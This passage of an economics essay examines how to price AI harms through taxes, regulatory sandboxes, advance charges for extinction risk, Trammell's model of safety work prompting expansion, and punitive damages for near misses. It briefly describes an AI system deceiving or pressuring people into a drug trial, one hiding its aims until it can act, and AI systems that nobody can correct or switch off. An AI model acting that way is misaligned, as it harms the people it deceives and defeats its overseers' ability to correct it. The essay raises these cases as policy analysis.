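A developer generally sells the same model to hospitals, banks and advertising agencies, and the harm may be quite different in each. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is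 coming. If one does come, some industries will be unable to switch back.

The best plan is for the least dangerous industries to adopt the new technology first and for the others to follow as confidence grows. In an example with a 20 percent chance that disaster is on its way, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if the technology grows faster, because a more powerful technology would also do more damage. The example's inputs are invented, but the reasoning does not depend much on them.

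Companies move too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, damage is spread evenly across industries from one to five times output, and companies count only its square root, so they treat damage of 4 as if it were 2. When only industries with damage of up to 2 should have adopted the technology, which is a quarter of them, three quarters already have.

A uniform tax on AI use slows adoption in every industry, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt, since the industries that bear the least damage themselves still go first. Suppose that AI in social media would do damage of 5, of which the platforms would bear 1, while AI in hospitals would do damage of 2, of which the hospitals would bear 1.8 because patients sue. Hospitals should adopt AI long before social media platforms, but under any uniform tax the platforms go first. Acemoglu and Lensman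 prove that a uniform tax can produce the best result only if the industries that do more damage to society also bear more of it themselves.

A separate tax for each industry would solve the problem, but the government would have to know the damage in every one. With the figures for the slower-growing technology, the formula gives a starting tax of about 7 percent of output for hospitals and 140 percent for social media, which is effectively a ban on its use there. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a cruder alternative, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage industries use the technology and bars the others until a set date. A well-chosen sandbox always improves on doing nothing, and it works better combined with a uniform tax.

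Any charge on computing power, or on the amount of text a model produces, is a uniform tax of this kind. So is a rule that makes developers pay a fixed share of all harm, if the share is an average over very different uses. One assumption in the model favors delay, namely that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If people can discover what AI does to schoolchildren only by using it in schools, a limited trial of the sort Guerreiro and colleagues propose would be better than keeping it out of all schools.

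### What a spoiled coastline is worth

Setting any of these charges requires putting a monetary value on harm that no market has priced. Faivre and Cen list this difficulty among the main weaknesses of corrective taxes. Governments have faced the same problem with damage to nature. Under American law, federal and state agencies act as trustees for wildlife and public waters and can claim compensation from polluters.

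After the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, the state commissioned a survey to find out what the damage was worth to Americans, most of whom would never visit. Richard Carson and his colleagues interviewed 1,043 people in their homes. They described the spill and a program of escort ships that would prevent another like it over the next ten years, then asked whether the person would vote for the program if it cost their household a certain one-time tax, which varied from person to person. From the share of yes votes at each amount, they estimated that the typical household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion in total for the roughly 91 million households that the sample represented.

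This method is called **contingent valuation**, and economists have argued about it ever since. In a study paid for by Exxon, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing a general wish to help birds, with little regard to how many. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded in 1994 that such surveys do not measure economic preferences, and that having no number would be better than having a bad one. Defenders replied that the bird survey was badly designed and that answers to careful surveys do vary with the size of the damage. A government panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had concluded in 1993 that good surveys were reliable enough to be a starting point in court.

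Polluters have paid less than the surveys' estimates of the damage. Exxon settled the governments' claims for damage to nature for $900 million, about a third of Carson's estimate. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the trustees mostly estimated the cost of restoring marshes and wildlife, and BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion. A later survey valued the damage at $17.2 billion.

Paying half the right amount is much better than paying nothing. In the earlier example with a harm of 40 per unit, it yields a net benefit of 160 out of a possible 180, compared with 100 when the developer pays nothing. Overcharging is also better than charging nothing, as long as the charge is less than double the true harm. At exactly double, 80 per unit, the developer stops at 2 units and the net benefit is 100 again. So Diamond and Hausman are right only about estimates that might be more than double the true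 harm.

The bird survey fails that test badly. Its answers imply a value per bird about 90 times higher in the small disaster than in the large one, so they are a poor guide to the harm that one more unit does, which is what matters for scale. A survey on elections would have the same weakness. People could say what they would pay for honest elections, but not what it is worth to have a million fewer people using a model that can fake a voice.

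Oil spills have other advantages as a subject for pricing. Everyone knows whose oil it is, a trustee has the right to sue, and scientists can count dead birds against earlier years. Diffuse harms from AI have these only in part:

| Harm | Where an estimate could start | Likely to be within a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Reported losses and extra security spending | Perhaps for the total, not for each developer's share |
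| Knock-on losses | Output lost after an accident | Only afterwards |
| Trust and elections | Surveys | No |
| Lost skills | Tests of people working without AI | Not yet |
| Help given to rivals | None | No |
| Job losses that count | Long unemployment and lost tax revenue | Perhaps |

Faivre and Cen think a tax may also be the wrong way to address harms to people's rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, even if those harms could be priced. A tax lets a company continue as long as it pays, and most people would not want a bank to be able to buy permission to reject loan applicants because of their race.

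## Extinction and permanent loss of control

If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. Liability restrains companies through the damages they expect to pay, and a company would expect to pay none for extinction, however strict the law or rich the company.

Permanent loss of control would have much the same effect. AI systems would run things people depend on, and nobody could correct the systems or switch them off. Some people might survive, perhaps in comfort. But no court could enforce a judgment against the systems, and the developer would have lost its assets like everybody else.

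A payment can therefore influence the developer only if it is due before the catastrophe. Damages for near misses would meet this condition, but only if a near miss happens. A more direct method is for a regulator to charge the developer before a training run or release begins. The charge would equal the regulator's own estimate of the added chance of extinction multiplied by the value of what people would lose. The government could spend the money on safety research or share it among the people at risk, who could not collect it after an extinction.

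Charging in advance also avoids the problem that some companies are too poor to pay for a disaster. Such a company can still cause one, but it can't start work until it has paid the charge.

### The price of a 1-in-1,000 risk

American regulators value a statistical life at $10 million, a figure based on what people give up to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

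In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per American (about $85,000). The amount can exceed a year's output because the person is protecting perhaps 40 more years of life.

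By the same method, the charge for a 1-in-1,000 risk would be $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for about 340 million Americans. That is more than the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI raised money the same month at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

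Smaller risks make the charge affordable. For comparison, the table uses Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts at $17 billion.

| Added chance of extinction | Charge for American lives | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | More than a year of US output |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | More than Anthropic and OpenAI are worth |
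| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | Five years of Anthropic's revenue |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | Six months of Anthropic's revenue |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | Less than three weeks of Anthropic's revenue |

These sums leave out the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. Valuing all eight billion lives equally would multiply each charge by about 24. Governments usually use lower values in poorer countries because people there have less money to spend on safety, but a developer could hardly defend this to them.

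The method also works less well for large risks, because it is based on what people pay to avoid small dangers to themselves, and almost nobody has $10 million to spend on avoiding certain death. So the figure for 1 in 1,000 is more reliable than the figure for 1 in 100. The method also counts extinction as 340 million separate deaths, with no allowance for the loss of everyone's children and successors at once. Loss of control has no comparable price, because we can learn something about how people value their lives from what they pay for safer cars, but they buy nothing that would show what they would pay to keep humans in charge.

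The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. In the earlier numerical example, charging more than double the true harm was worse than charging nothing. Honest estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 100 or more, so a regulator is very unlikely to set a charge within a factor of two of the true harm.

Even the right charge could block a worthwhile AI system. Suppose a system raised American economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. The extra output would be worth about $2.5 trillion in the first year, so the country might reasonably accept a 1-in-1,000 risk. But the developer would collect only part of the gain and might be unable to pay the charge. To correct this, the government would have to pay the developer for the benefits it couldn't collect, perhaps trillions of dollars, while charging it trillions for the risk.

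### How much safety would be worth buying

Jones asks how much the whole country should spend on reducing the danger. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. He thinks the risk from AI is at least as large.

In Jones's main example, the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random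 from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent. In 65 percent of the runs, the country should spend at least 1 percent of output. In a third, it should spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

The larger estimates look too high even at Jones's own value for a life. Giving up 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one year's.

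A smaller claim still holds after the correction. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, notes that one percent of output is more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years, that is more than $3.1 trillion, a little less than the price of a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the spending is worthwhile if it removes a risk of about 1 in 1,100. On Jones's assumptions about how effective the spending is, the initial risk would have to be a little under 3 percent, instead of 1 percent, to justify it. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI experts was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," and this seems right, even though the number may be far below 15.8 percent.

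Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research. Developers do not currently pay such a tax or otherwise pay for the risk.

### Developers would die too

A developer would also lose from an extinction. Suppose it is worth $1.5 trillion and has 5,000 employees. At the official value of $10 million per life, the employees' lives are worth $50 billion, which brings the developer's total stake to $1.55 trillion. The lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the developer bears about 1/2,200 of the loss. At a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, the expected loss is $1.55 billion for the company and its staff and $3.4 trillion for the country.

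That comparison understates how much fear of their own death restrains the people who decide, because there are only a few of them and each has only one life. An executive who could gain $100 million from a launch might value her own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure. At a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, her expected loss is $1 million, so she goes ahead. At 1 in 10, it equals her $100 million gain, so the launch is no longer worth it. This fear can therefore deter reckless projects, but a charge in advance would stop a developer at risks hundreds of times smaller.

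Owners' fear of losing their company can also make them more cautious. In Gan's racing model, this fear would lengthen the development of AI that surpasses human scientists from 18 months to 55 if there were no prize for arriving first. The race overwhelms this caution, though less so with fewer rivals. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing developers and 53 percent with two.

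Self-preservation also gives a developer little reason to slow down if it expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company may even believe that racing makes everyone safer because it is more careful than its competitors. Self-preservation most strongly restrains a developer that is well ahead, believes the danger is real, and knows that the danger comes mainly from its own work.

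Some safeguards protect only strangers, but a safeguard against extinction also protects the developer. A developer that cares about its own survival may then feel able to scale up further or faster.

### Trammell's model

Philip Trammell's model shows how far this response can go. There is one developer and no race. People outside the company have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The developer then chooses *C*, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it, so *C* is another name for scale. The probability that humanity survives is

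e^(−*C*/*S*).

With no AI, *C* is zero and survival is certain. More capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely. If both double, the probability of survival stays the same.

Extinction is worth 0 to the developer. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of a world without advanced AI. Trammell measures capability by the benefit it brings, so each unit of *C* adds 1. A developer with a high *k* thinks life is already good and has a lot to lose. The developer chooses the *C* that makes its expected value,

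e^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*),

as large as possible. A little more capability raises the value of survival in proportion to 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival in proportion to 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal, which gives

*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, it builds nothing.

A developer with a *k* of 1 chooses a *C* of 1 when *S* is 2, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. Then a breakthrough doubles *S* to 4. If the developer kept *C* at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78 percent. But it now chooses a *C* of 3, and the chance falls to 47 percent. The last two columns of the table give the expected value of each outcome, first to this developer and then to a society that has a *k* of 3 because its members are happier with life as it is.

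| | *C* | Survival | Value to the developer (*k* = 1) | Value to society (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Before the breakthrough (*S* = 2) | 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| After it, capability unchanged (*S* = 4) | 1 | 78% | 1.56 | 3.12 |
| After it, developer expands (*S* = 4) | 3 | 47% | 1.89 | 2.83 |

The developer knows the odds, expects to die if things go wrong, and still prefers the last row, so its choice isn't a mistake. The society would rather the developer had never started, and loses 0.28 when the developer expands from 1 to 3. Part of the problem is therefore a difference in values, which the right charge could correct for by making the developer act as though its *k* were 3.

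Correcting the difference in values doesn't remove the risk, however. If the society with a *k* of 3 made the decision itself, it would build nothing before the breakthrough, when *S* is 2, and would survive for certain. After the breakthrough it would raise *C* from 0 to 1, which would lower its chance of survival from 100 to 78 percent for a gain of about 4 percent in expected value. A developer that shared society's values completely and counted every death would choose the same. Offsetting would then be efficient in the economist's sense, but the safety breakthrough would have raised the chance of extinction from zero to 22 percent.

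Safety work has this effect because it reduces the risk that comes with each unit of capability. Twice as much safety work lets the developer have twice as much capability with the same chance of survival. The developer may then choose more capability and less survival, as a shopper may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes when carrots become cheaper. If *k* is zero, meaning the developer sees life without AI as no better than extinction, the developer keeps the chance of survival at 37 percent however much safety work there is. If *k* is above zero, more safety work lowers the chance of survival toward 37 percent once the developer has started to build. Safety work would raise the chance of survival only if the developer considered life without AI worse than extinction.

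Trammell chose this formula for simplicity, but the pattern holds for any formula in which extra safety work lets the developer multiply its capability without changing the risk. The pattern could fail if some safety work makes modest systems safer but does nothing for powerful ones. For example, a method that made a *C* of 1 completely safe but left a *C* of 3 as dangerous as before would give the developer a reason to stay at 1.

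### When there is a ceiling

The model assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. In practice a developer runs out of useful things to do with it, or the costs of computing outgrow the benefits. Suppose that even without any danger, capability above 3 wouldn't be worth having. A developer with a *k* of 1 reaches that ceiling when *S* is 4. Until then, more safety work makes extinction more likely. Beyond that point, it no longer leads to more capability, so the chance of survival rises from 47 percent to 69 percent when *S* is 8, and to 90 percent when *S* is about 30.

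The ceiling can also be so low that the breakthrough in the table does no damage. If no *C* above 1 were useful, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent.

Trammell illustrates the importance of the ceiling with heroin and alcohol. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because most people are too afraid to try it. If it became as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and kill more people. Heroin use has a lot of room to grow because it is far below its ceiling, the amount people would take if it were harmless.

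Trammell thought that AI developers were near their ceiling when he wrote, but that this might well change if they became able to build systems with enormous benefits and a large risk of disaster. The delays over hacking in 2026 suggest that developers were already below the ceiling for their most dangerous systems.

A government can also create the ceiling. In the model, a legal limit of 1 on *C* would have the same effect as running out of uses, and safety work would no longer lead to expansion.

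### Whose survival?

Trammell's developer and society differ in how much they like the world as it is. They may also compare the danger of AI with different alternatives. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) treats the launch of a superintelligent system as a single gamble that would also protect humanity from other dangers. Waiting makes the gamble safer but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. If the risk of the launch falls by 10 percent a year and humanity's other extinction risks total 0.1 percent a year, it is best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

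A government worries about its own destruction as well as humanity's. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year that a nuclear war would destroy it, the same formula implies that it should launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9 percent. If a rival then published a safety technique that cut that risk from 12 percent to 5, the government might launch when everybody else would have preferred to wait. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the risk of extinction.

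In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches much higher numbers by counting only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system might find cures for disease and aging. If it brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. An immediate launch would then lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

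Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk when waiting would make the launch safer. Most of his calculations favor building the system quickly, then delaying its release by months or a few years to study it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." About 62 million people die each year, or three quarters of a percent of the world's population. If AI could prevent those deaths at once, another year of waiting would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

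The 97 percent figure shows the trouble with averaging. A device that killed 97 percent of people tomorrow, chosen by lottery, and gave the rest 1,400 years each would also raise average remaining lifespan. Each person would face the same odds as in Bostrom's gamble, yet hardly anyone would call the device's inventor a benefactor. Bostrom also finds that people who value their first extra decades more than their last should generally wait longer, but a modest preference of this kind doesn't lower the acceptable risk by much.

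### People who don't exist yet

The $3.4 trillion also counts only people now alive. Jones leaves future generations out of his main estimates because he wants to show that self-interest alone justifies spending on safety. When he adds one future generation, as large as the present one with whole lives ahead of it, the loss from extinction triples and his spending figure rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. The unit problem in the model affects both spending figures, but not the tripling of the loss.

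Some philosophers would go much further. Toby Ord and William MacAskill stress that trillions of people might live in the future. If each of a trillion future people counted as much as an American does today, the charge for a 1-in-1,000 risk would be $10,000 trillion, more than 300 years of American output. No company could pay even for a one-in-a-million risk, so the charge would amount to a ban on anything with a measurable chance of causing extinction.

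The opposing view is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On this view, the end of humanity is as bad as the deaths and losses of the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom adopts this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but doesn't claim that it is the whole truth. A preface to the online version says that a full assessment would have to include other important factors, and that he left an analysis covering future people for later.

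A middle position counts future people but gives less weight to those further in the future. The charge then depends heavily on how quickly the weight declines. A benefit that continues forever is worth 20 times its yearly value if the weight falls by 5 percent a year, and 100 times if it falls by 1 percent. Two economists who agree about everything else could therefore set charges that differ by a factor of five, and collecting more data would not settle their disagreement.

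### A loss that can't be averaged out

Expected cost is an obvious guide for the company that pays the bills, because thieves hijack many of its agents every year and its actual losses will be very close to the expected amount. But humanity can go extinct only once. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction comes true, there are no 999 other outcomes to average the loss against.

A defender of averages can reply that people face other single gambles, such as surgery, and still weigh the outcomes by their probabilities. On this view, the question is how much better the good outcomes are, not whether to weight them by probability, and people may not have to count a thousandfold increase in wealth as a thousand times better.

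The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on that judgment. In a talk in July 2025, Jones described a choice about whether to use AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start. Someone who gains the same well-being from each doubling of income would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. Someone whose gains level off as income rises would accept 2 percent or less, because they would value a longer life much more than extra consumption. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, even the more cautious person would accept about 25 percent, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

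*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) explains a rule that Jones derived for a simpler version of the choice. Under this rule, a country should run the AI as long as its growth rate divided by its yearly risk of extinction is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today that value is about 6. Growth of 10 percent with a 1 percent risk gives 10, so the country should go ahead, but with a 2 percent risk it gives 5, and the country should never start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and eventually they should switch the AI off. The gamble is less attractive if the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. In one of Houlden's examples, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15.

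In the extreme case where AI makes people infinitely rich and well-being rises without limit as income does, the formula implies that any chance of extinction short of certainty is acceptable. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the formula, or at least the assumption that well-being has no limit.

Because a developer that waits can still launch later but nobody can undo an extinction, someone who judges risks by expected value should also count what people would learn during a delay. Bostrom does this in one version of his model, where each round of safety tests either brings the launch forward or pushes it back. Houlden finds that a six-month pause can be worth as much as 3 percent of the value of the future, or can reduce that value slightly, depending on how fast safety improves during the pause and how heavily people discount the future. Counting the value of waiting supports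 some delay but sets no fixed limit on risk.

### Consent

A patient who chooses heart surgery accepts the risk for her own recovery, but a developer that launches a superintelligent system imposes the risk on everyone, including healthy people and people who refused. Bostrom acknowledges that people would choose different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young people who are content with their lives have less to lose by waiting. Even if everyone accepted his calculations, any single launch date would force some people to take a risk that was bad for them.

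Money could in principle compensate some people for this risk. If a government shared out a $3.4 trillion charge, each American would receive $10,000 for bearing a 1-in-1,000 risk, and many might think that a fair price. Others would refuse at any price, but the developer couldn't exclude them from the danger. People abroad would receive nothing unless their governments also got a share. A Pareto improvement, in which nobody ends up worse off, is therefore impossible.

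In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström objects more bluntly to Bostrom's conclusion, calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 without an AI catastrophe. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone his age should be in more of a hurry than most people, but Häggström thinks the danger is too high to justify hurrying.

People who want to stop AI development don't always reject pricing its risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. At that probability, Jones's method would also set a charge nobody could pay, so their dispute with him is mainly about the odds.

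People who reject pricing risk would object even if the odds were small and everyone agreed on them. They think a company has no right to gamble with other people's lives, and that paying a fee doesn't give it one. But airlines and power stations also put strangers in some danger without asking each of them, and few people would close them down. If a project carried a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction, or an average of 8,000 deaths worldwide, a regulator that prices risk would charge the developer and let it proceed. Someone who insists on consent would stop the project or ask for a decision by governments that answer to the people at risk, and no single country's government answers to all of them.

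## Adding up the unpaid harm and choosing a remedy

To judge offsetting, we need to estimate *u*, the unpaid harm per unit of scale, summed over every kind of harm. *u* is hard to estimate because the largest harms are often the least certain.

Take an invented developer whose general-purpose AI agent shops, pays bills and writes messages for millions of people. A new filter has just cut its paid harm from 40 to 20 per unit, mostly by stopping thefts from customers, and it is growing from 6 units to 8. After the filter, its harms might look like this:

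| Harm | Expected cost per unit | Paid | Unpaid | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts that the developer refunds | 18 | 18 (100%) | 0 | High, because it keeps records of claims |
| Injuries and losses that need a lawsuit | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) | Fair |
| Disasters larger than its assets | 4 | Almost none | 4 | Low |
| Harms spread thinly or never priced | 19 | 0 | 19 (100%) | Low |
| Extinction and permanent loss of control | 1 | 0 | 1 (100%) | Very low |
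| **Total** | **50** | **20 (40%)** | **30 (60%)** | |

Shrinking an entry because it is uncertain would bias the total, since a low-confidence estimate could be too low as easily as too high. It is better to raise and lower the uncertain entries and see whether the verdict changes.

### Three verdicts

Two other hypothetical developers show how much the total can vary. One sells a narrow tool that reads and pays invoices for businesses. The other runs a frontier system, one of the most capable in the world, which writes software and does AI research. The frontier system is so much larger that its figures are in billions of dollars a year instead of millions.

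| Unpaid harm per unit | Narrow tool | General agent | Frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries and losses that need a lawsuit | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Disasters | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Thinly spread or unpriced harms | 2 | 19 | 24 |
| Extinction and loss of control | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total (*u*)** | **5** | **30** | **90** |

Once they have the filter, all three pay for 20 of harm per unit and grow from 6 units to 8. In the numerical model, the extra scale is no longer worthwhile once *u* exceeds 10, and the filter itself does net damage once *u* exceeds 70.

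The narrow tool is below both thresholds. Its net benefit rises from 150 to 280, compared with 270 if the developer had stayed at 6 units. Offsetting is harmless in the economist's sense, though the people who bear the 5 in unpaid harm may disagree.

The general agent falls between the thresholds. The filter raises its net benefit from 0 to 80, but without the expansion the net benefit would have been 120. This result holds even if the estimate of the thinly spread harms is far off. If those harms were zero, *u* would still be 11, just above the first threshold, and they would have to more than triple before the filter did damage.

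The frontier system is past both thresholds. Society's loss grows from 360 to 400. Each unit causes 110 in total harm, and even the most valuable unit yields only 100 in benefits, so the best scale is zero.

This result assumes that the filter protects only the people the developer compensates. If the same safety work had also halved the risk of extinction, *u* would have fallen from 90 to 65 and the loss from 360 to 200, even with the expansion. Someone judging a safety measure should therefore ask first which entries it reduces, and then how much the developer grew afterwards.

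The thresholds of 10 and 70 are specific to this example, and a real developer would have its own. Suppose a company expects a filter to add $200 million a year to its profits, of which $50 million comes from 10 million new users. If the company collects most of the benefits, the new users are worth having as long as each causes less than $5 of unpaid harm a year, and the filter is worth having as long as each causes less than $20. The company knows its profits and number of users, but the estimate of unpaid harm has to come from somebody else.

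### If the extinction estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

More than half of the frontier system's unpaid harm comes from the entry for extinction risk. If American lives are valued at the official total of $3,400 trillion, an entry of 50 ($50 billion) implies a 1-in-68,000 annual chance of extinction per unit of scale, or about 1 in 8,500 at a scale of 8. The table shows how the results change if the true chance is ten times lower or higher.

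| Yearly chance at a scale of 8 | *u* | Before the filter | After, scale held at 6 | After, scale raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 85,000 | 45 | −90 | 30 | −40 |
| 1 in 8,500 | 90 | −360 | −240 | −400 |
| 1 in 850 | 540 | −3,060 | −2,940 | −4,000 |

At the lowest estimate, the result for the frontier system is the same as for the general agent: the filter helps, and the expansion wastes part of the gain. The result changes at a chance of about 1 in 14,000, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. For AI as a whole, Friedman reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent, ten times the median answer in the 2023 survey of experts. The choice of whose lives to count changes the result even more. If all eight billion people count equally, the extinction entry is 24 times larger, and the filter does net damage even at the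 lowest estimate.

But in every row, holding the scale at 6 is better than letting it rise to 8. That would be true even if the risk of extinction were zero, because the system's other unpaid harms come to 40. Nobody knows the number that determines whether the filter did good, but the case against the expansion doesn't depend on it.

### Three identical sets of accounts

An auditor who counted only the harms that developers had paid for would find no difference between the three developers. Each would have paid 20 per unit in refunds and settlements, 160 in all, and the filter would have raised each one's profits from 180 to 320. The auditor would conclude that each developer pays for the harm it does and that each expansion created 20 of value. For the frontier system, the auditor's estimate of total net benefit would be wrong by 720.

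The error always makes the developer look safer than it is, especially when its victims have little chance of collecting compensation. It also distorts comparisons over time. If the law made it easier to sue, settlements would rise and the developer would look more dangerous, even though its product had not changed.

A milder version of the mistake is to count only the harms that someone has measured well. For the general agent, that would leave the refunds and perhaps the lawsuits, so *u* would be 6 and we would conclude that the expansion was harmless.

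### Damages for near misses

The frontier system's entries for disasters and extinction total 60 per unit, and no court could collect much of that after the event. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages for near misses.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer never intended the system to pursue its task this way. In this case people could notice and sue, but the developer couldn't have been sure of that beforehand.

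Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect for, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss that courts could expect to compensate. Suppose the system carried a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction, which makes *N* $3.4 billion. If the expected losses of all patients (*C*ₜ) come to $100 million and one patient lost $1 million (*C*ₚ), her share of *N* is a hundredth, or $34 million.

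The last fraction adjusts that share according to how closely her injury relates to the larger danger. If precautions that halved her expected harm would also halve the risk of extinction, *E*ₚ is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of these values across all compensable harms. A patient whom the system deceived would therefore receive more than one harmed by a mistyped dose.

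Developers could train a system not to do the small, visible things that lead to lawsuits, while leaving the underlying danger in place. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about." The formula partly addresses it. If a developer halves the expected losses of patients without reducing the risk of extinction, each remaining patient's share doubles, and the expected punitive bill is still $3.4 billion. The developer gains only by eliminating such cases altogether. A system capable enough to hide its aims until it could act on them might produce no such cases.

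Rare near misses cause a second difficulty. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the system will do some compensable harm first, the punitive award has to be $340 billion for the developer's expected bill to reach the right amount, $3.4 billion. Few companies could pay a $340 billion award. Weil suggests a much simpler method, estimating *C*ₜ from the harm that the system has actually done. But the award would then be $3.4 billion, and the developer's expected bill only $34 million.

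American law also limits punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The patient's award would be 34 times her loss. Weil doesn't expect courts to change these rules on their own. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks a statute that gave developers clear notice might ease the constitutional problem.

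A jury would also have to choose a value for *N* after hearing experts who disagree. The economist Robin Hanson once proposed a fixed formula instead, which raised damages according to how many dangerous traits on a checklist a system showed. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and thinks juries need only be right on average, since a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that any program to reduce AI risk has to assume some estimate of the risk, at least implicitly. That is true, but some programs need a much more accurate estimate than others.

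### Charging more than the harm

A court that can't make companies pay for extreme risks could make them pay more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua analyze this approach in a 2026 article in the *Economic Journal*. Their 2024 draft, *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, gives self-driving vehicles as an example. AI in such a product can cause ordinary accidents and may also bring a small risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. If companies owe more than the actual loss, they leave less to the AI and more to the human user. Chen and Hua find that this can make society better off even if companies then do less safety research.

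The general agent shows why multiplying payments is attractive. Its developer pays 20 for each unit, which does 50 of harm, so a law that multiplied the payments by 2.5 would lead the developer to choose the best scale, 5. Net benefit would rise from 80 to 125.

Chen and Hua also find that when companies can direct their research specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits the risk can do better. The frontier system example suggests one reason. If the developer's payments were multiplied by 5.5, it would pay for the full harm of 110 per unit and would shut the system down, as it should. But if another filter then halved the ordinary harm it pays for, from 20 to 10, its bill would fall to 55 per unit and the system would grow to 4.5 units, although each unit would still do 100 of harm. Society would lose about 100.

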